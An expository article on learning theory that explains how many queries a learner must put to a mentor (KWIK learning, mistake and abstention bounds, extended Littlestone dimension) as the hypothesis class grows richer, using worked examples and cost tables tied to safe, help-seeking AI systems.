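# How the number of questions to a mentor grows with the richness of the hypothesis class

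## What a query bound counts and what makes a hypothesis class rich

A query bound is a proved upper limit on how many times a machine-learning system asks for help, or on how often it still asks as time goes on. The system, called the learner, faces a long series of decisions. At each one it can act alone or query a mentor, a trusted person or policy that supplies an answer. Some researchers want to build safe AI systems this way because most learning algorithms find out what works by trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that nobody wants a surgical robot to learn by trial and error, and propose that high-stakes systems have a designated supervisor, such as a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle.

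*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a doctor who sees a patient with ambiguous symptoms and must either risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. The referral is an abstention, and in most of the models covered here an abstention triggers a query.

Suppose the doctor measures one blood value, a whole number from 1 to 1,023, and patients below a certain danger level can safely go home. The doctor does not know the danger level, which could be any whole number from 1 to 1,024 (at 1,024, everybody can go home), so there are 1,024 candidate rules. These rules form the hypothesis class. In other applications, the class contains policies for acting or models of a whole world.

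The specialist's verdicts shrink the set of possible danger levels. If a patient with a value of 300 is safe, every danger level of 300 or lower is wrong. The hypotheses that no observation has yet contradicted form the version space. The doctor can now send home a patient with a value of 250, because that patient is safe under every remaining hypothesis. A patient with a value of 400 is safe under some remaining hypotheses and in danger under others, so a doctor who must not err refers the patient to the specialist.

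### Two assumptions behind the bounds

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this procedure into a formal game, KWIK learning, in which the learner must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. The game assumes realizability, meaning that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. If it isn't, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner then acts without asking. Designers therefore have a strong reason to make the class large. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, goes nearly as far as possible by admitting every computable probability distribution, a class that contains all of today's valid theories of physics. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, discuss the small end of the range and consider a finite list of possible environments unrealistic for many settings.

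The game also lets an adversary choose which cases arrive and in what order. A learner that acts in the world influences which situations it meets next, so its inputs do not come from any fixed distribution, and Li and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold in this setting. As a result, the bounds limit the total number of questions but not when they are asked, and a learner that has asked nothing for a year may still have most of its questions ahead of it. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, points out that an adversary can repeat one familiar case for as long as it likes before presenting the unfamiliar ones.

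### What a question costs

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much human time it takes to supervise agents learning to play video games. A person watched each agent and blocked moves that would lead to a catastrophe, until an automatic classifier had enough examples to take over. The total time is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each one takes. In the game Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, and the roughly 20,000 judgements took about four hours. Only 120 of them concerned catastrophes. If catastrophes had occurred only once in 100,000 observations, as they did after the agent had learned to avoid them, collecting the same training set would have taken 110 days. The overseer watched every frame. A learner that asks selectively should need far fewer judgements, and a query bound is a limit on that number.

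A mentor has limited attention as well as limited time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding assistant, describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the assistant's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the study to argue for automated review, but the decline is a problem for any scheme that relies on a mentor, since the basic theorems assume that the thousandth answer is as good as the first. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, cites the cost of a capable mentor as a reason to study learners that abstain without asking anyone.

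### Ten mistakes or 1,023 questions

Suppose a doctor has to decide every case and finds out afterwards whether the decision was right. A good strategy is to follow the majority of the version space, the rules that have fit every case so far. Littlestone's short proof that this works draws on an older idea of repeated halving. Each mistake eliminates every rule in the majority, which is at least half of the version space. If the class starts with N hypotheses, at most N/2ᴹ remain after M mistakes. The true rule is never eliminated, so N/2ᴹ is at least 1, and M is at most log₂ N. With 1,024 rules, the doctor makes at most 10 mistakes.

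An adversary can force all ten mistakes. It sends a patient with a value of 512, on whom the rules split evenly, and declares the doctor's decision wrong, whichever it was. Then it sends a patient who splits the remaining 512 rules, and so on. A learner that follows any one surviving hypothesis instead of the majority vote is sure to eliminate only that one when it errs, so the guarantee worsens to N − 1 mistakes (Sutherland and Hu, *Online Learning*, course notes, 2025).

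A doctor who may never be wrong cannot rely even on a majority of 1,023 to 1, because the one dissenting rule may be the true one. This doctor has to refer every patient on whom any two surviving rules disagree. Li and colleagues show that each referral removes at least one hypothesis, whatever the specialist answers, so N − 1 questions always suffice for N hypotheses. The 1,024 danger levels can require this many. Suppose the true level is 1,024 and patients arrive with values 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first patient is unsafe only under the rule with danger level 1, so when the specialist answers that the patient is safe, only that rule is eliminated. Each later patient also eliminates one rule, and the doctor is certain only after 1,023 referrals. A doctor who followed the majority would treat the same patients without a mistake until the last one, where the vote is tied.

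When the majority of hypotheses predicts wrongly, at least half of them are ruled out, but the answer to a question may only confirm what nearly all of them already predicted. If the doctor could choose the patients, ten well-chosen referrals would locate the danger level by the same repeated halving, but the doctor can't choose who comes.

### Measures of richness

The simplest measure of a class's richness is the number of hypotheses in it, but this doesn't work for infinite classes. A Bayesian learner can handle an infinite list because it gives each hypothesis a prior weight, the probability it assigns before seeing any data, and the weights add up to at most 1. Hutter extends the halving argument to this case. The learner predicts the answer supported by the most weight among the surviving hypotheses. With two possible answers, each mistake at least halves the surviving weight, which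 cannot fall below the weight w of the true hypothesis, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With 1,024 equally weighted rules, w is 1/1,024 and the limit is again 10.

One way to set the weights is by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program for a hypothesis. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. A hypothesis with a description length of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this simplicity prior as following both Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, since no computable hypothesis gets weight zero, and Occam's preference for simple explanations.

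The three measures can be converted into one another. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so up to 2ⁿ hypotheses can have programs of that length, each with a prior weight near 2⁻ⁿ. There may be fewer because some strings aren't valid programs and different programs can express the same rule. Conversely, at most 1/w hypotheses can have a weight of w or more, because the total weight cannot exceed 1. The table applies both counts to classes of 2ⁿ hypotheses and calculates how long the questions would take without breaks, using the 0.8 seconds per question that Saunders and colleagues measured.

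| Bits per hypothesis | Hypotheses, at most | Mistakes under majority vote, at most | Questions if each removes one hypothesis, at most | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 | about 1 million | 10 days |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 30 | about 1.1 billion | 27 years |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10²² years |

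Two further measures depend on the patterns of answers the hypotheses can produce, not on the number of hypotheses. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The class of all yes-or-no rules on three inputs has eight members and VC dimension 3. The doctor's class has VC dimension 1. It can label any single patient safe or unsafe, but no danger level makes a patient with value 300 unsafe and a patient with value 400 safe. This remains true if the level can be any real number, so an infinite class can have VC dimension 1.

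A class with low VC dimension can still allow many rounds on which any prediction is risky. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs such rounds with a class of VC dimension 1, in which each hypothesis answers yes along one path through a branching tree and no everywhere else.

The Littlestone dimension is the smallest mistake bound that any learner can guarantee when an adversary picks the inputs. It is 10 for the 1,024 danger levels, as the even splits showed. If the level can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep choosing the midpoint of the remaining interval forever, so the dimension is infinite. Sutherland and Hu prove that the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and, for a finite class, at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses.

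Neither dimension determines how many questions a learner needs if it must never be wrong. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 batches of a medicine is contaminated, and each hypothesis names a different batch. A learner that may err can declare every batch clean until it is wrong once, which reveals the answer, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. A learner that may not err might have to ask about 1,023 batches before it is sure. Balsubramani uses a class of this form to show how far the number of questions can exceed the number of mistakes.

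### When a bound is vacuous

A learner cannot ask more questions than it has decisions to make, so a bound above that number is vacuous: it is true but rules nothing out. If the doctor sees 1,000 patients in a career, a limit of 1,023 referrals allows the doctor to refer all of them. Over a million patients, the same limit means that at least 99.8% are not referred. With 30-bit hypotheses, the limit is about 1.1 billion questions, and a machine that makes one decision per second would need 34 years to make that many decisions.

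Plaut and colleagues require the number of queries to be sublinear in the number of time steps, so the share of decisions that need the mentor falls towards zero over time. This requirement is sensible but lenient. Any fixed limit meets it, even 2¹⁰⁰ questions, because the theorem allows an unlimited number of time steps. For a system with a finite working life, we should compare the limit first with the number of decisions the system will make, and then with the hours its mentor has.

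A learner with a vacuous bound may not ask all the time. The bound may be vacuous because it allows for an unlucky order of cases that never arises, or because the proof is crude. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on agents that consider all programs, contains a bound that is vacuous for the second reason.

In that paper's proof, each wrong prediction eliminates at least one program no longer than the true one, so a true program of K bits allows about 2ᴷ errors. The paper concedes that the agent would be inadequate for realistic applications if this limit were sharp, and conjectures a limit proportional to K.

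The order of cases can matter just as much. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reviews the setting where inputs come from a fixed but unknown distribution and the learner must never err. Over T cases, abstentions then grow no faster than s log T, where s is the star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs in which, for each input, some hypothesis disagrees with a common reference hypothesis on that input and agrees with it on the rest. For the danger levels s is 2, because only the nearest patient on either side of the reference level can be singled out in this way. So a doctor whose patients arrive at random needs few referrals, although the worst order of patients could require 1,023. For the contaminated batches s is 1,023, and random arrival does not bring a comparable reduction.

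Any hypothesis about a realistic environment will take far more than 30 bits to write down. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long. A mentor could correct 1,000 mistakes in an afternoon, if the mistakes were harmless, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions is more than the number of decisions any system will ever make. Whether it is practical for a learner to ask before it acts therefore depends on how many hypotheses the mentor's answer typically eliminates when those that describe the physical and social world disagree. It could be a large share of them or only one, and the size of the class alone does not determine which.

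## A learner that must never be wrong

The requirement that a learner abstain rather than err is older than KWIK learning. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*) trace the idea to earlier work on "reliable learning". In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces answers yes only when yes is correct and no only when no is correct. The program may also output "I don't know". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required the algorithm to be useful, meaning that with high probability its program abstains on only a small share of cases.

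Rivest and Sloan's example is a simplified version of the rule for who counts as a dependent for US income tax. A program might never learn how the rule treats a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations in between have died. They accept this because the case is so rare, but if it does come up, they want the program to abstain rather than misclassify her.

They could measure usefulness as a share of cases because their cases came at random from one fixed distribution, so strange cases were rare. In KWIK learning, an adversary may present strange cases one after another. Li and colleagues therefore kept the ban on errors but limited the total number of abstentions instead of their share.

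### The protocol

The learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two tolerances. The first, ε, is how far a prediction may be from the truth, and the second, δ, is the highest acceptable probability that a run fails. Before the first round, the environment picks the true hypothesis h* from H, and it may pick whichever one is hardest for the learner. Every round then has the same steps:

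1. The environment chooses an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or "I don't know".
3. If the learner predicts, its prediction must be within ε of the true value h*(x). One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner abstains, it observes the answer. This is h*(x) itself or, in the noisy versions, a random observation that depends on it.

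The number of abstentions must stay below a limit B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts. Li and colleagues want this limit to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class. With yes-or-no answers and no noise, the algorithms below never predict wrongly and don't use the tolerances ε and δ, so B is a single number.

Replacing each abstention with a guess turns any KWIK learner into one that answers every case and makes at most B mistakes. A class that can be learned with few questions can therefore also be learned with few mistakes. However, some simple classes can be learned with few mistakes but require very many questions.

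The learner sees an answer only when it asks for one, so the protocol doesn't correct wrong predictions. If h* is outside the class, Li and colleagues still require the limit on abstentions to hold, but they can't require accuracy. They list adapting KWIK learning to such cases as an open problem.

### Memorizing cases or eliminating hypotheses

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The learner asks about every input the first time it appears, stores the answer and repeats it whenever the same input returns. With a finite set X of possible inputs and no noise, the learner asks at most |X| questions. It does not use the hypothesis class.

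The enumeration algorithm does use the hypothesis class. Like the doctor who may never be wrong, it predicts only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees. Otherwise it abstains and deletes every hypothesis that the mentor's answer contradicts.

Each abstention deletes at least one hypothesis but never h*, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. If the version space becomes empty, the learner can conclude that the truth was not in the class.

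Li and colleagues compare the two algorithms using a bar with n regular patrons. One patron is an instigator, whose presence leads to a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. The owner sees who is there and wants to predict whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know which patrons have these roles. Memorization may need 2ⁿ questions, since every possible group of patrons is a separate input. Enumeration needs fewer than n(n − 1) questions, since there are only n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles. With 10 patrons, 2ⁿ is 1,024 and n(n − 1) is 90. With 40, they are about 1.1 trillion and 1,560.

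The owner does so well because each answer can eliminate many hypotheses. If five of the ten patrons come in, 25 of the 90 hypotheses predict a fight because they place the instigator among the five present and the peacemaker among the five absent. A quiet evening eliminates these 25, and a fight eliminates the other 65. Even the least informative groups, a lone patron or everybody but one, split the hypotheses 9 to 81. The first answer therefore leaves at most 81 hypotheses, and 81 questions are always enough, slightly fewer than the general bound of 89.

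The query bound doesn't account for the memory that enumeration needs. Balsubramani notes that storing the version space explicitly can take an exponential amount of memory. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, no computer could run the algorithm as written, however few questions it asked.

### One exception among 2ⁿ cases

The example of the contaminated batches of medicine uses a standard hard class, the singletons. The inputs are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and under each hypothesis exactly one string is positive and the rest are negative.

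An adversary can force a learner that never errs to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. It shows the learner a new string in every round and answers each question with "negative". As long as at least two candidates remain, the earlier answers don't settle whether the current string is the positive one. The adversary can therefore make either prediction wrong, so the learner has to abstain. Each answer removes one candidate, and the learner isn't certain until only one is left.

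In the protocol, the environment fixes h* in advance. This makes no difference if the learner's behavior is predictable, because the environment can then work out the whole game beforehand. A learner that randomizes gains very little. If it may fail in 1% of runs, it can pick 1% of the strings at random and declare them negative without asking, so it asks 1% fewer questions.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs to make only one, but in the medicine example that mistake is releasing the contaminated batch, which the mentor was there to prevent.

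Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that the learner still needs 2ⁿ − 1 questions if it can choose which strings to ask about, even though choosing the cases helps so much with the danger levels. The adversary in the proof again answers "no" every time, and each "no" removes at most one candidate.

A different kind of question does help. Angluin also considers a learner that proposes a set and asks whether it contains every positive string. If it doesn't, the mentor replies with a positive string that the set lacks. For the singletons, one such reply reveals the answer. A mentor who knows which batch is contaminated could end the search by pointing to it, but in the KWIK protocol the mentor only judges the current case.

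The task also becomes much easier if the strings arrive at random from a fixed distribution and the learner may be wrong on a small share of them. Angluin shows that the number of examples it needs then grows in proportion to n, not 2ⁿ. If no positive string has turned up after that many examples, the learner can guess, because any string it hasn't seen is probably rare. This is reasonable when all errors are equally bad, but it doesn't protect against a rare but catastrophic case.

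### Rules with many conditions

The same difficulty arises with conjunctions, which are rules that apply when all of a list of conditions hold, as with singletons. For example, a chemical plant might have 40 on-off readings, and opening a valve might be safe only if reading 3 is on, reading 17 is off and reading 28 is on. The learner knows that the rule has this form but not which readings matter.

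If the learner may err, it can answer "unsafe" whenever it is in doubt. Li and colleagues give a limit of n + 1 mistakes for this strategy, where n is the number of readings. After its first mistake, the learner knows one safe state of the plant. Every condition in the rule must hold in that state, which leaves at most one candidate condition per reading. Each later mistake gives the learner another safe state, in which at least one of the remaining candidates fails and can be dropped. With 40 readings, the learner makes at most 41 mistakes.

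According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions for the same class, which is about a million when n = 40. One way to arrive at such a number is to group the 40 readings into 20 pairs and consider only the 2²⁰ rules that require a specific reading from each pair to be on. The adversary then presents only states in which exactly one reading of each pair is on. Each of these states is safe under exactly one of the rules, so the learner is again looking for a single positive case, this time among 2²⁰.

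Angluin's results imply that the learner may need even more questions if a rule can specify "on" or "off" for every reading. Each complete rule then fits exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ possible states, and the learner may need 2⁴⁰ − 1 questions, or about 1.1 trillion. At 0.8 seconds each, a mentor would take about 28,000 years to answer them.

The 41 mistakes are all unnecessary refusals to open the valve, and the learner can benefit from them only if somebody tells it that a refusal was unnecessary. Somebody therefore has to review the states in which it refused, and most of these reviews may only confirm that the refusal was right. The figure of 41 counts the corrections but not the reviews. If the mentor does the reviewing, the workload can be as large as the million questions under the KWIK protocol.

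### How much one answer can rule out

All of these counts depend on how evenly the surviving hypotheses split on the inputs that arrive. Sayedi and colleagues show that the bound of |H| − 1 cannot be improved if, for every set of two or more hypotheses, there is an input on which exactly one of them disagrees with all the rest. The adversary can then keep presenting such inputs and give the label that the majority predicts, so that each answer eliminates only one hypothesis. Danger levels meet this condition because a patient whose value equals the lowest remaining level is unsafe under that level alone. The singletons also meet it, but the bar does not, because no group of patrons separates one of the 90 hypotheses from the other 89.

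Suppose instead that the bar's owner can't rule out any pattern of fights. Ten patrons form 1,024 possible groups, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ hypotheses, one for every way of marking each group as "fight" or "no fight". The enumeration bound is enormous here, but memorization needs at most 1,024 questions, only one more than the class of 1,024 danger levels needs. Each answer about a new group eliminates exactly half of the remaining hypotheses.

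For N distinct yes-or-no hypotheses, the learner needs between log₂ N and N − 1 questions in the worst case. Enumeration gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose the learner sees every input once. Since it never errs, the answers to its questions determine all of its outputs and therefore the true hypothesis, and q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q hypotheses. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, the number of questions could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1. Li and colleagues knew of no dimension that would show where a class falls in this range, though one was found in later work on learners that may make a few mistakes.

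Even a class at the lower end may be useless in practice. The owner who can't rule out any pattern eliminates half of the hypotheses with every question, but still has to ask about every group of patrons that comes in, because a learner can skip a question only if earlier answers settle it.

This is a serious problem for rich classes, because a class can produce the same result without containing all 2¹⁰²⁴ patterns. Suppose the class contains the true rule and, for every possible input, a version of that rule that differs only on that input. When a new input arrives, the true rule and the version that differs there both fit all the earlier answers, but they disagree on the new input, so the learner has to ask. It will ask about every new input, just as if it had memorized the answers. Programs can easily express such exceptions, since a program for a rule needs only enough extra length to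 name one input and reverse the output there. A class that contains all programs up to some generous length will therefore contain many rules together with their exceptions, and a learner that must ask whenever any remaining rules disagree can't dismiss the exceptions as implausible.

### Noisy answers

So far, a single answer has been enough to refute a hypothesis. This is no longer true if the answers are partly random, for example because a mentor judges the same borderline case differently on different days.

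Li and colleagues start with a biased coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p. The learner must state p to within ε, and it may fail with probability at most δ. There is only one input, so one question would be enough if the answer were p itself. Instead, each question yields one toss. The learner abstains T times and takes the average of the T tosses as its estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

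T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

For an error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the learner needs 185 questions. This number grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises it to about 18,400, while keeping the error at 0.1 and reducing the chance of failure to 0.1% raises it to about 380.

*Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, describes a learner of this type that predicts how a human would answer a question. Each hypothesis is an "expert" that gives a probability for the answer. If the predictions of all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of them. Otherwise it abstains, sees the human's answer and rewards or penalizes the experts accordingly.

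Li and colleagues calculate how many questions it takes to choose between two such experts. The learner uses only questions where the experts' predictions differ by more than ε. For each expert, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) of these questions, the less accurate expert has the larger total with probability at least 1 − δ/3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,300 questions, whereas one would be enough if there were no noise.

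For K hypotheses, the learner can compare the experts in pairs, and a refined version of the argument gives a bound of (K/ε²) ln(K/δ), up to a constant factor. Even ignoring that factor, 1,024 hypotheses with the same tolerances require about a million questions, compared with 1,023 in the noise-free case. Noise multiplies the count by about a thousand, but the count still grows roughly in proportion to K.

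Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, reach a bound of the same order with a Bayesian learner. The learner predicts the next symbol in a sequence and sees each symbol whether or not it has abstained. It starts with equal weight on each of the K hypotheses, predicts with their weighted average, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit the data. Its error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Over an infinite run, the expected total error is at most ln K, or about 7 for 1,024 hypotheses. So the learner makes seriously inaccurate predictions in only a few rounds, and their number grows only with the logarithm of K.

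However, the learner can't tell which rounds these are, because it would need to know the true distribution to calculate its error. Instead, it uses an upper estimate of the error. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, dropping any that gave the observed symbols a much lower probability than the average did, and abstains if some plausible hypothesis is too far from the average. With high probability this prevents inaccurate predictions, but the estimates can total on the order of K ln(K/δ), whereas the true errors totaled about ln K. The learner therefore asks nearly all of its questions to confirm that its predictions are already good.

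Lattimore and colleagues call this dependence on K unfortunate, but note that it arises only in the worst case, when just one hypothesis at a time differs from the average. They expect better bounds for easier classes. That worst case is the noisy counterpart of a single exception among 2ⁿ cases.

They also cover infinite lists of hypotheses with unequal prior weights. In that case, 1/w roughly replaces K, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description, 1/w is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The learner usually doesn't know w, so it must assume a value low enough to be safe, and a lower value means more questions.

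These bounds leave a designer few classes to choose from. *Reliable prediction* reports that KWIK-learnability is hard to prove for anything richer than linear predictors or a short list of experts.

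## A learner allowed a few mistakes

Li and colleagues could list classes that a KWIK learner handles with few questions, but they had no general way to recognize such classes. In 2008 they posed the open problem of whether every hypothesis class has a "dimension" from which KWIK bounds follow. The answer came eight years later from research on a learner that may be wrong a fixed number of times.

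Sayedi and colleagues introduced this learner in 2010. In each round it answers yes, answers no or abstains, and it may give at most k wrong answers over the whole run. With k = 0 it must never be wrong, as in KWIK learning. Unlike a KWIK learner, which sees the correct answer only after abstaining, this learner sees it after every round.

For the contaminated batches of medicine, allowing one mistake reduces the number of abstentions from 1,023 to zero. The reduction is smaller for other classes, but still large.

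### The egg-dropping puzzle

Suppose a class has 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, and the learner may make one mistake. When the surviving hypotheses disagree about an input, the learner answers with the majority if the minority has fewer than 1,024 members (the square root of the class size), and abstains otherwise.

Each abstention removes at least 1,024 hypotheses, whichever side was right, so at most 1,024 abstentions can happen before the mistake. If the learner makes its mistake, the minority was right, and fewer than 1,024 hypotheses remain. From then on it abstains whenever any two of them disagree, which can happen at most 1,022 times. The total is below 2,048, whereas a learner allowed no mistakes can need 1,048,575 abstentions.

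Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is a version of a well-known puzzle. Somebody has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the person would have to try floor 1, then floor 2 and so on, because a broken egg ends the search. With two, the person can move up in large steps until the first egg breaks, then use the second to test the floors above the last safe drop one by one. If the first egg is dropped from floors 14, 27, 39 and so on, with each step one floor shorter than the last, 14 drops are always enough.

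A surviving egg corresponds to an abstention, which removes a large block of hypotheses, and a broken egg to a mistake, which leaves only a small block. Having one egg left corresponds to having no mistakes left, so k permitted mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs. If the learner also adjusts its threshold as it goes, the limit on its abstentions with one permitted mistake falls from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or 1,448 for this class.

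For k mistakes, the learner abstains when the minority is larger than s = |H|^(k/(k+1)). Each abstention removes more than s hypotheses, so at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions come before the first mistake. That mistake leaves at most s hypotheses, and the learner starts again with a lower threshold and one mistake fewer. Each of the k + 1 stages allows the same number of abstentions, so the total is at most

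(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)).

Once k reaches log₂ |H|, the learner can follow the majority every time and never abstain. The table gives the limits for 2²⁰ hypotheses, again with 0.8 seconds per question.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, at most | Time to answer them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 (enumeration needs one fewer) | 10 days |
| 1 | 2,048 | 27 minutes |
| 3 | 128 | under 2 minutes |
| 20 | 0 | none |

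Allowing a few mistakes helps much less in a very rich class. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, one permitted mistake lowers the limit to 2⁵⁰¹ questions, and nine lower it to about 10³¹. With 99 permitted mistakes, the limit is 102,400 questions, which a mentor could answer in about 23 hours. To keep the number of questions manageable, the number of permitted mistakes has to grow roughly in proportion to the description length.

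### A dimension for each class

This formula depends only on the number of hypotheses, so it gives the same limit for a million singletons as for a million danger levels. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found a measure that distinguishes such classes. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the worst-case number of rounds in which the best learner errs or abstains, if it may err at most k times. When k = 0, it counts only abstentions.

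Zhang and Chaudhuri describe the adversary's plan as a tree, which amounts to the following game. Let D(V, k) be the dimension when the version space is V and the learner has k mistakes left. If V has one member, D is 0. Otherwise the adversary picks an input on which the members of V disagree, and an answer y that it will give if the learner abstains. Let V₁ be the hypotheses in V that answer y, and V₂ the others. The learner has two sensible options:

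- It can abstain, which leaves V₁ and all k mistakes.
- It can predict y. The adversary then declares this wrong, which leaves V₂ and k − 1 mistakes.

Predicting the opposite of y would leave V₁, just as abstaining does, but would also use up a mistake. The learner picks the option with the smaller remaining dimension, and the adversary chooses the input and y to make that minimum as large as possible:

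D(V, k) = 1 + max min{ D(V₁, k), D(V₂, k − 1) }.

With k = 0 the learner can only abstain, so D(V, 0) = 1 + max D(V₁, 0).

In an example with four batches of medicine, A to D, exactly one is contaminated. With k = 0, the adversary presents A and answers "clean", which leaves three hypotheses. It then does the same with B and C, leaving one, so the dimension is 3.

With k = 1, the adversary presents A again. If y is "clean", the learner predicts "clean". If that prediction is a mistake, only the hypothesis that names A remains, and the game ends. If y is "contaminated", the learner abstains, and the answer again leaves only that hypothesis. The remaining dimension is 0 in both cases, so D is 1.

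Other classes of four hypotheses give different values:

| Class of four hypotheses | No mistakes allowed | One mistake allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One contaminated batch among four | 3 | 1 |
| Four danger levels | 3 | 2 |
| Every pattern of answers to two inputs | 2 | 2 |

One mistake helps less with the danger levels because the adversary can present a patient in the middle of the range. Two levels remain whether the learner abstains or errs, so the learner needs one more round to tell them apart.

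Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the dimension is optimal for each individual class. An adversary that follows the maximizing choices can force any deterministic learner with at most k mistakes to err or abstain D times. A learner that follows the minimizing choices errs or abstains at most D times, because each error or abstention lowers the remaining dimension by at least one. For yes-or-no questions without noise, D(H, 0) is therefore the KWIK dimension that Li and colleagues asked for.

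To calculate D directly, however, one has to work through the whole game, which is hopeless for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. It is more useful in proofs. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that D(H, k) is at most the largest t for which

1 + t + (t choose 2) + … + (t choose k + 1) ≤ |H|.

The sum on the left also appears in the egg puzzle, where it counts the possible records of t drops with at most k + 1 breaks. For danger levels, D equals this limit. With 2²⁰ levels, D is 1,447 for one mistake, 184 for two and 71 for three. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels and 99 mistakes, D is more than 37,000, so a better algorithm could not reduce the 102,400 questions by a factor of three.

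### Infinite classes and wrong labels

The dimension also applies to infinite classes. If the danger level can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite for every k, so allowing any fixed number of mistakes still leaves the number of abstentions unbounded.

Now suppose there are infinitely many batches, and up to three of them are contaminated. A learner that may make three mistakes never has to abstain, because it can call each new batch clean. If it may make only two, the number of abstentions has no limit. After both mistakes, a third contaminated batch may still exist, so the learner has to abstain on every new batch. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that, in general, the number of abstentions is limited only if the learner may make at least as many mistakes as there are possible exceptions.

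Wrong labels cause the same difficulty. Zhang and Chaudhuri let the answers differ from some hypothesis in the class on up to l inputs of the adversary's choice. These differences could be a mentor's occasional mistakes or real exceptions that the class leaves out. If the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, its abstentions can be unlimited even when it randomizes and the class contains a single hypothesis, since any new input might be an exception. Li and colleagues had also asked how KWIK learning could work when the truth is outside the class. If a learner may never be wrong, one possible exception is enough to make the number of questions unlimited.

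If k is at least l and the class is finite, the limit on mistakes and abstentions together is finite again:

e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.718.

With 2²⁰ hypotheses and three possible exceptions, this is 11.4 million for three permitted mistakes and 609 for six.

### What a permitted mistake is worth

With 2²⁰ danger levels, the first permitted mistake saves about 1,047,000 questions in the worst case, the second about 1,260 and the third about 110. At 0.8 seconds per question, the first saves the mentor almost ten days, the second 17 minutes and the third a minute and a half.

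If a wrong discharge could kill a patient, a hospital should spend the ten days asking questions. With 2³⁰ levels, allowing the first mistake saves 27 years of questions. The hospital can't wait that long, so it has to either accept the risk of a mistake or do without the system.

The mistake budget limits the number of errors but not the harm they cause. The learner errs when it follows a large majority that is wrong, and the adversary chooses the input where this happens, such as the contaminated batch.

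*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) assigns a loss to each outcome instead of setting a budget. A mistake incurs a loss of at most 1, and an abstention incurs a fixed loss c. The learner does not see the right answer when it abstains, so abstaining is not a query in this model. Each of K candidate rules specifies both what to predict and when to abstain. Over T rounds, the algorithm's expected loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

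The bound now depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. With 2²⁰ rules, a million rounds and c = 0.1, the excess is at most about 5,300. This is possible because the learner sees the right answer after every prediction and can work out the loss each of the K rules would have had in that round. However, the bound allows thousands of mistakes, so it is of little use if one of them could be catastrophic.

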